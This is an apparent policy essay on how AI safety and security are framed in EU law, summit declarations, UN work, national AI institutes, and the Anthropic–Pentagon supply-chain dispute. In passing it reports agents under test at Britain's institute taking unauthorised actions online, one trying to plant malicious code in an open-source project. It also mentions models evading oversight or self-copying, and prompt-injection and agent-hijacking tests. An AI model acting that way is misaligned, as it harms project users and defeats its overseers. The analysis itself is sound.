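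ETSI treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, and the British work behind its standard was similarly narrow. In *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the UK government said it had focused on security risks to AI rather than on "wider issues such as safety" or cyber risks that stem from AI. A certificate based on such a standard is therefore not evidence that a system is safe.

### The electricity-network assistant

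Suppose an electricity network operator in the EU buys its assistant from a software company that built it on another developer's general-purpose model. The AI Act's high-risk list includes AI systems used as safety components in the supply of electricity, so the company has to decide whether the assistant is a safety component.

The European Union's Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude tools used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or automation. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts. The software company's assistant is probably a safety component if it recommends which lines to switch off, even though a planner makes every decision. Staff usually take its advice, and bad advice could put a crew to work on a live line. An assistant that only finds duplicate requests is probably not a safety component. The Act also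 exempts some systems that do only preparatory work, but a provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasons before release.

If the assistant is high-risk, three organisations have duties. The model's developer has to meet Article 55 if its model poses systemic risk. The software company has to meet Article 15 and, if it sells the assistant as a product, usually the Cyber Resilience Act. That law generally does not cover software sold purely as a cloud service, so the company then has to prove the assistant's cybersecurity under Article 15 directly. The network operator has to use the assistant as instructed, assign competent people to oversee it, and meet its own cybersecurity duties under NIS2, an EU law on essential services.

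The software company cannot inspect everything the model's developer did. The AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the developer will provide, and the Omnibus made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. The AI Office supervises the model, while a national authority supervises the assistant. This split applies even if one company makes both, because the Omnibus excludes critical infrastructure from the AI Office's exclusive powers over such combinations. The two authorities may have to exchange information to discover that a flaw in the model led to a faulty recommendation.

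Nobody outside the software company has to approve the assistant before release. Among the uses on the high-risk list, only biometric systems currently need outside assessors, so the company assesses its own product. Some of its evidence can support both safety and security:

| Evidence | Use for safety | Use for security |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the training data | Finds errors and gaps, such as poor rural records | May find poisoned examples |
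| Tests with hidden instructions in repair requests | Show whether false advice would reach a planner | Show resistance to prompt injection |
| Rehearsal of a night without the assistant | Shows that staff can cope with a breakdown | Shows that staff can cope after an attack |
| Accuracy on 10,000 past requests | Shows how often ordinary advice is right | Almost none |
| Declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act | Little by itself | Can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements |

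The model developer's attack tests are useful background for the software company, but they do not replace its own tests, because the assistant reads different documents and has different tools from those in the developer's tests.

The most obvious duplication is in risk assessment. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act each require one from the software company, and NIS2 requires the network operator to assess cybersecurity risks. All three assessments could cover the same forged repair request. Article 9(10) of the AI Act allows a provider to combine its AI risk management with procedures that other EU laws require. Under the Omnibus, guidance on such combinations is due by August 2027. The Omnibus also calls for joint standards, but both the guidance and the standards focus on AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The assistant is on the separate list of high-risk uses, so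 its maker will probably get less help.

The security standards would also not address several harms the assistant could cause. A security audit could confirm that the assistant had followed an unaltered repair procedure exactly, even if that procedure endangered a hospital. The standards would likewise not address a hallucinated outage record, advice that is less accurate for rural customers, or an assistant that has learned to leave out warnings.

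Article 15's cybersecurity paragraph only partly covers misuse. Access controls can limit what an employee sees, and monitoring may reveal unusual questions. But an employee who sells answers they had permission to request is not an "unauthorised third party" and does not change the assistant's outputs. The paragraph fits this case poorly, so the software company would have to consider such sales as foreseeable misuse under Article 9.

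### Separate standards or a single management system

The main argument for separate standards is that security needs its own tests, which a company could otherwise skip by offering its accuracy figures instead. Attack methods also change quickly, and standards organisations can update a narrow security document without reopening disputes about fairness or acceptable risk. The link to the Cyber Resilience Act also depends on separation, because a declaration under that Act can show compliance with part of Article 15 of the AI Act only if that part is clearly defined.

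Supporters of a single management system can point to problems with separate ones. Three risk assessments take longer than one and may contradict one another. Two teams may each leave a problem to the other, as could happen with misleading inputs under NIST's framework. Security measures can also reduce safety, and a company will not notice if it records the benefit in one file and the harm in another. ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's standard for AI management systems, already gives organisations a structure for handling AI risks together, though it does not contain detailed attack tests.

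Companies can accept both arguments. The first is that requirements and evidence should stay separate, so that strong results in one area cannot hide weak results in another, and the second is that whoever makes the decisions should have all the results available. The Code of Practice does both, with separate commitments for safety and security measures but a single judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

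The software company would face such a decision if it wanted to stop the assistant from reading engineers' free-text notes. Tests could measure the trade-off between security and accuracy, but someone with authority over both would still have to decide.

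## Safety and security in summit declarations and UN work

Summit declarations are political statements, not treaties, so no one can fine a government for ignoring one the way EU authorities can fine a company for breaking the AI Act. Declarations still show which dangers rival governments are willing to name together, and officials reuse the declarations' wording in later texts.

### Five texts from four summits

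The countries at the AI Safety Summit (2023), held at Bletchley Park in England, focused mainly on "frontier" AI, meaning models at least as capable as the best then available. In their declaration, they attributed its risks to "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Their idea of safety therefore included protection from deliberate harm. They wanted AI to be safe and trustworthy, but they never used the word "secure" or discussed protecting the models from theft or tampering.

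In May 2024, leaders at the AI Seoul Summit added the word "secure", calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They named hardly any dangers and treated safety as one of three related goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity.

Ministers meeting the next day were far more specific. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they warned that a model might help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They suggested that risk assessments consider how well safeguards resist "malicious adversarial attacks", the first mention of attacks on AI systems in a summit text. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which risks become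 severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

The AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris was mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and competition. Its statement kept "safe, secure and trustworthy", but in longer lists with words such as "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". The only risks the signatories promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", and they set no thresholds. The statement dropped the specific warnings about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it has a paragraph on "Trust and Safety" that praises the earlier summits. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* therefore goes too far in concluding that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

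The declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (2026) went further, calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" without using the words "safe", "safety" or "risk". One of the summit's working groups was called "safe and trusted AI", but the matching heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". The signatories recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" without mentioning attackers or what they might want. They also recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. This and the other new initiatives are voluntary.

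| Text | Which of the three words appear | Dangers named | Main promises | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safe, trustworthy | Misuse, loss of control, cyber and biological risks, disinformation | Joint research on frontier safety; risk-based national policies | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | All three | Almost none | Support for AI safety institutes and cooperation between them | 10 countries and the EU |
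| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | All three | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of oversight, attacks on safeguards | Work on thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | All three | Threats to information integrity, market concentration, digital divides | A platform for public-interest AI; research on jobs; support for new UN bodies | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
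| New Delhi, February 2026 | Secure, trustworthy | No specific threats from AI | Voluntary platforms and guidance | 89 countries and two international organisations by 24 February |

The New Delhi Declaration had 88 signatories on 21 February and 91 on 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) lists the first 88 as 86 countries and two organisations. For Paris, the summit's own list has 60 names, but CSIS counts 61 and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64.

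### The refusals in Paris

The United States and Britain attended the Paris summit but did not sign its statement. A British spokesperson told the BBC that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, including one on cybersecurity, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

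The Law Gazette noted that the American government declined to give its reasons. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that governments should put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety. But he also stressed security in another sense. According to DW, he warned that countries that buy cheap technology from authoritarian states let those states "infiltrate, dig in and seize your information infrastructure".

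Britain's explanation is hard to reconcile with its endorsement a year later of the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention national security and contains even less on governance. The government may have changed its mind about what a declaration should contain, or had other reasons for its decision in Paris. Critics suspected it wanted to stay close to Washington. Downing Street denied this and said the decision was about Britain's "own national interest". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC it was difficult to see exactly what the government disagreed with in the statement.

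### From a UN resolution to a scientific panel

The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" got much of its diplomatic standing from the UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024. The Biden administration introduced the resolution, and *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) counts 193 countries in support, including China. Two months later, the leaders in Seoul cited the resolution by title and said it had "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards".

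In September 2024, UN members committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular intergovernmental dialogue. The signatories in Paris reaffirmed this commitment. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations and written by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, describes the bargaining that followed. Developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative influence over the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague founding resolution.

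The resulting Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, four of whom work mainly for big American technology companies. The panel reviews existing research and publishes a report every year, whereas the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to produce each assessment. The AI panel can also issue shorter briefs on urgent matters, with less scientific review, as it did after the Hugging Face breach. Annual reports suit a fast-moving technology, but they leave outside scientists less time to find mistakes.

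The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Its findings are organised into seven domains rather than around the General Assembly's three adjectives, "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy". Security shares a domain with "systems" and the environment, and reliability shares one with management and governance. "Safety" appears in only one domain title, as "child safety". An official who wants to know whether a hospital can depend on an AI system would have to read across several domains.

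The panel also describes a dilemma in which governments need evidence to make good policy but may run out of time to act before the evidence is clear. Computer security offers a partial answer, since specialists routinely repair vulnerabilities before anyone has exploited them, without waiting for evidence of damage. This works less well for misalignment, because developers often don't know how to repair a fault they have found.

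The report's first audience was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. Delegations therefore had less than a week to study it. The panel's website offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French, so delegates who work in Chinese or Russian had to rely on the summary or translate the full report themselves. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027 and will use the panel's next annual report as its scientific basis.

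### What the limit to civilian AI leaves out

The General Assembly's resolution of March 2024 applies only to AI "in the non-military domain". A note on the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits it to "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with earlier summits. Excluding military AI probably makes agreement easier, because governments don't have to discuss their own weapons.

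The limit also prevents negotiators from discussing some of the most dangerous uses of AI, including weapons that select their own targets, AI in nuclear decisions and cyberattacks by armed forces. They also cannot discuss how well armies protect their own AI from tampering, which was AI Now's concern.

Governments also discuss military AI at a separate series of summits, with different participants, which began in The Hague in 2023. Kraus mentions an understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi on limiting AI in nuclear decisions, and an American-led declaration on responsible military use. At the Paris summit, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, a separate statement called for human oversight in warfare and restrictions on fully autonomous military systems. The United States and Britain did not sign that statement either.

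General-purpose models are not clearly civilian or military, because an army and an electricity company can use the same model. If a spy copies a model's weights from a commercial developer and passes them to an army, the theft concerns civilian AI but the later use does not. Negotiators could agree on how developers should protect their weights without being able to discuss the military use of stolen weights, which is one of the main reasons to protect them.

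The limit to non-military AI does not explain why the Paris and New Delhi texts omit terrorism and weapons. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon is not using military AI, and the ministers in Seoul had explicitly addressed that danger. The summits could have covered national security more fully, as Britain wanted in Paris, without covering military systems.

### Did governments retreat from safety?

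Kraus argues that liberal democracies have retreated from AI safety, and the wording of the summit declarations supports this. The Bletchley declaration contains "risk" or "risks" 18 times, the Paris statement once and the New Delhi declaration never. Kraus adds that the G7's 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety", although the group had agreed its code of conduct for developers two years earlier. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the appetite for significant regulation "appears to have waned".

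Word counts are weak evidence of policy, though. Britain's summit was about safety and India's was about impact, so the declarations would have differed even if no government had changed its policy. A more useful sign is whether governments dropped work they had promised or begun.

The Seoul ministers had wanted proposals for thresholds before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains none. In early 2025 the European Commission withdrew a planned law on liability for harm from AI, and the EU later postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. The United States declined to support the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*.

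Company promises also changed between summits. At the Seoul summit, developers committed to frontier safety frameworks, and CSIS found that many complied. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies in New Delhi promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their systems in more languages. Such tests can reveal safety problems that English tests miss, but neither promise deals with attacks or loss of control. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Nolan that delegates had discussed these risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but that the official outcome omitted them.

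Other work continued or expanded. The UN created its panel after the Paris summit, and the EU kept to its timetable for regulating the most capable models. Kraus also lists joint testing by national AI institutes, a first dialogue on AI between Britain and China, and new laws in American states, but considers such examples increasingly exceptional. Kraus wrote this in August 2025, before the UN panel had published anything or EU enforcement had begun.

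Governments also put more effort into securing the supply chains behind AI, such as those for chips and critical minerals. On 15 November 2026, ten countries including the United States, Britain and India signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to protect these supply chains. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) lists "AI security and resilience" among five proposed areas of joint work. A reliable supply of chips helps protect a country from hostile powers, but it does not make an AI system harder to attack.

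Governments therefore did retreat from safety in their joint summit declarations, and to some extent in regulation, but they did not give up working on it. The change began before President Trump's return to office. Kraus points out that France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding EU rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, when French officials hoped the start-up Mistral would become a European champion.

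### More countries, broader language

Some observers see the new wording as a gain. Most governments have no frontier developers to regulate, and many care more about access to computing power, training for their workers and systems that work in their languages. A declaration on these subjects gives them a reason to take part. Only three African countries joined the Bletchley declaration, while at least twelve joined the New Delhi one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, was glad that companies had made any commitments in New Delhi. He told Nolan that the commitments might begin a process leading to binding international agreements on safety.

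Much of the growth in signatories came from longer guest lists, so their number is weak evidence that the wording attracted them. According to CSIS, the British hosts capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, so almost every country they invited must have signed. France welcomed more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries and got about 60 signatures.

A text can also keep the word "safe" and win broad support. The General Assembly's resolution promoted AI for sustainable development and kept "safe, secure and trustworthy", and no country opposed it. The two most prominent countries to join between Paris and New Delhi were the United States and Britain, neither of which had asked for more attention to development. The New Delhi text may have suited Washington better than the Paris one because it leaves out the UN dialogue, human rights and gender equality, and endorses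 "industry-led voluntary measures". Nolan describes the American delegation's public position in New Delhi as a rejection of centralised oversight, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

### Proposals now before governments

After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing bodies such as the UN panel. The summits have continued, and Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in 2027. Outside government, more than 200 politicians and scientists called in September 2025 for international "red lines", meaning bans on specified uses and behaviours of AI. They suggested, for example, a ban on designing biological weapons. Such a ban would specify the harm directly, without relying on the word "safety" or "security".

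Researchers at Chatham House, a London policy institute, disagree more about when governments should act, and with whom, than about what they should do. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that rapid progress may not be politically possible until there is a crisis, and recommend preparing for one. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to promote cooperation among middle powers, meaning countries that have influence but less than the United States or China. Those two countries control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan, so an agreement without them would leave out most of the places where people train advanced models.

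*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, December 2026) proposes that Britain use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to secure global guardrails against loss of control. Krasodomski stresses that Britain needs both countries on board. However, the United States boycotted the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, and the other members adopted a declaration without it (SAIIA, *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder*). A statement on development may be good enough without the United States, but an agreement on controlling advanced AI would achieve little, because many of the leading developers are based there.

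Addressing loss of control would also require Britain to bring safety and security specialists together, because testing whether a model tries to evade oversight is safety work, while keeping it inside an isolated computer system depends on security. The Seoul ministerial statement has the most detailed existing language on loss of control, but China did not sign it. China and the United States both accepted the Bletchley declaration's vaguer warning about "unintended issues of control", which makes it a more promising basis for a British draft.

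## How government AI institutes moved towards security

National AI institutes do most of governments' testing of advanced AI, and in 2025 the two best known dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The international network of such institutes also dropped the word in December. Because an institute can change its name and carry on as before, any changes to its mandate, staff and work matter more than the new name.

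### Britain's narrower remit

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the British institute in 2023 to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. The Independent reported in 2025 that the institute's remit covered crime and security, but also AI's wider effects on society, the risk of AI becoming autonomous, and how well safeguards work.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the work of the renamed institute "won't change", but the same UK government press release said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Both statements can be true only if the institute had been doing little on those subjects. Kyle (2025) implied this in a written statement to Parliament ten days later, describing the priorities as ones the team had "always focused on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said that it had concentrated on security from the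 start. Sunak's original remit was wider, but it is less clear how much work stopped.

In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the department would deal with bias elsewhere, through its Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. Kyle did not say whether those teams would be able to test unreleased models, as the institute does. Without such access, they may not discover that a new model is biased until people are using it.

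The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse of AI, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It would work with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation to assess scientific capabilities with both peaceful and harmful uses. Kyle also told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including those anyone can download.

The institute's remit still covered misalignment, though Kyle did not use the term. His letter cites a warning from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. The institute therefore kept much of what researchers call AI safety. It also studies attacks on AI systems, a field it shares with a separate Laboratory for AI Security Research and with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on the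 subject.

### What changed in the United States

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, announced the change there more bluntly. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". But he also promised that commercial AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards", so he was objecting to regulation, not to security testing.

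Under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI remains part of NIST. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also has to:

- compare the capabilities of American AI systems with those of adversaries;
- look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems;
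- guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments;
- help to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

CAISI's work includes both security research (searching for backdoors) and economic policy (resisting foreign regulation). Its scientists may find it awkward to develop shared test methods with European colleagues while the institute has instructions to oppose some of the rules those methods could support.

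The institute lost its director before it was renamed. Elizabeth Kelly, who had led it under President Biden, left after President Trump issued an executive order on AI, according to a commentary by Siddharth Yadav for ORF Middle East, a think tank. In February 2025, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that the institute might face job cuts.

Much of the technical work continued. The institute's staff published their tests of agent hijacking in January 2025, and CAISI helped run a large public competition on the same problem after the change. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in its response (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). That fairly describes the testing, but not the instructions on foreign regulation.

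### A network for measurement

The international network began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities. Members would research the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, develop common methods of testing, agree on how to interpret results, and help countries at all levels of development take part. The testing plans included joint exercises and sharing results from members' own tests.

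In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* uses "safety" only in the network's old name, and gives public trust and wider use of AI as reasons for better testing. The new name does not mention security either. It describes the members' work but not the harms they want to prevent, which probably makes it easier for governments with different priorities to stay in the network.

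Joint testing needs common methods because institutes can test the same system correctly and still get different results. In CAISI's hijacking tests, for example, attackers succeeded more often when they could keep trying. If one institute allowed a single attempt and another allowed 25, a minister comparing their reports might think they had tested different agents.

The network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the British institute, the guidance is for evaluators who are independent of the developer. It covers:

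1. defining the purpose of an evaluation and choosing suitable benchmarks;
2. making results comparable, by controlling the model's settings and the scoring rules;
3. eliciting capabilities, which means repeatedly adjusting the instructions and tools to find out how well the model can perform;
4. keeping records of the tests and finding errors in them.

Members also published their own papers. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions, which matters to the electricity network operator because its assistant includes more than the underlying model. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to identify first which decision a test will inform, then start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The institutes' network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

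Agreement on methods does not extend to what evaluators should look for. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement that tests should have clear objectives, be repeatable by others, and consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may not work equally well everywhere. But members and companies left open whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an explanation of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. An institute focused on biological weapons and one focused on unfair treatment could follow the same guidance and run entirely different tests.

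### Germany's new institute and Britain's agreement with Canada

Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute, known as DE-AISI. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) traces the wider interest in the idea to a public debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's model Claude Mythos against German banks. The institute will study the capabilities and risks of advanced models and work with other countries towards common standards.

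As of September, the government had not settled the institute's exact mandate. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to focus on threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty, and to stay out of regulation. That would be close to the current remit of Britain's institute. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence favour a remit that includes privacy, ethics, human oversight, and the use of AI in areas such as employment and healthcare. This would be even broader than the British institute's remit under Sunak.

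Wählisch also warns that testing itself can be dangerous. In July 2026, AI agents under test at the British institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and one tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. Staff discovered and disclosed the behaviour, and set out to change how they run tests. Wählisch argues that Germany should hold its own institute to the security standard it expects of AI companies.

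In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 "Science of AI Safety Partnership" as an AI security partnership, although Canada still has an AI Safety Institute. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will work on compatible security standards and regularly exchange information about capabilities, risks and test methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

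For sensitive reports they plan to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels". The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which share intelligence. Only four of them belong to the ten-member network of AI institutes, so the other six members would be outside such a channel. If Britain discovered a dangerous capability and reported it that way, Canada would know, but the institutes in Japan, Kenya and France might not. But Britain might be unwilling to share some findings at all without a secure channel.

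### What a security mandate brings

A national-security mandate can help an institute get funding. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the British institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The mandate's contribution to that funding is hard to judge, because the institute was already testing frontier models before it changed its name.

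The argument about knowledge is stronger. Judging whether a chatbot's answers would help someone build a chemical weapon requires knowing which steps are difficult, and governments keep much of that information secret. The British institute works with defence scientists and the national security community. CAISI's own evaluations of these risks are unclassified, but it coordinates with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

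Companies may also be more willing to show an unreleased model to an institute that can protect it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests and attracting technical specialists despite paying less than private companies. However, the institute has no legal power to demand a model. Wählisch points out that this makes criticism risky for an institute, since a company that dislikes its findings can refuse to cooperate next time.

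### Washington's control over access

In 2026 the American government took much more control over who could use new models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order calling for a "voluntary framework", under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Both became available again on 1 July.

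Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that it had permission for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could have the two developers' new models. Lawfare's analysis describes this as licensing in practice.

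The administration has not published the framework, and in early November it was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, especially those about weapons. There seems to be much less reason to keep developers and allies from knowing which kinds of result lead to a restriction, or whether signs of misalignment count as well as skill at hacking. The United States also belongs to the network whose members agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the tests.

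In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them. An official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. This is partly reasonable, because a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities could expose weaknesses that American agencies want to repair first. The official's other reason was that "they're American companies". Anthropic made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to a set of American organisations and did not give it to the British institute.

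On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had again allowed developers to share models with Britain before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

British legislation could require companies to submit models for testing, but that might not help if American export controls forbade it. The institute's security mandate did not protect it from delays either. The more a government regards a model as a national-security asset, the more reason it has to delay access, even for an ally's testers.

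### A developer's influence as a security risk

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon extended the idea of security further. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

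In late February and early March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government uses to exclude suppliers on security grounds. He relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two different courts.

| | District court in California, August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law for the military | A supply chain security law from 2018 |
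| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish the company for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
| Position in November 2026 | In effect | In effect, but Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California looked closely at what Anthropic could do. The Pentagon had first argued that the company kept backdoor access to its models after delivery. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that it had no such access, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government still said it did not trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's public criticism. Lin also noted that a few days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic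 as essential to national security, under a law that could have compelled it to supply Claude.

Judge Gregory Katsas of the appeals court wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin's order describes one case of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff were using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic helped resolve it, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

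These findings are partly compatible, because a company may be unable to alter a copy of its model already running on a government network but still decide how to train the next version.

The appeals judges disagreed about whether a security risk requires somebody with bad intentions, and definitions of AI security differ on the same question. The majority cared about "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as saying the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

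At the hearing in May, two judges had also raised the unpredictability of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried the model might not work as the government wanted, and that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability is a reliability problem that affects every developer's models, so it cannot by itself justify excluding one company.

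Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a better case for the designation. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he argues that it cannot both embed its product in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because the power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the company never intends sabotage. Computer security specialists would recognise this as a concern about availability, because a commander who has planned around a tool needs it to work.

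That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason to treat the developer's control as sabotage. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that openly agreed licence terms now count as a supply-chain risk. The ruling could also discourage safety work, since developers make models safer largely by training them to refuse some requests. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should use such measures and make them hard to remove. A company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon now has a reason to build fewer of them into its models, or to train a separate version without them.

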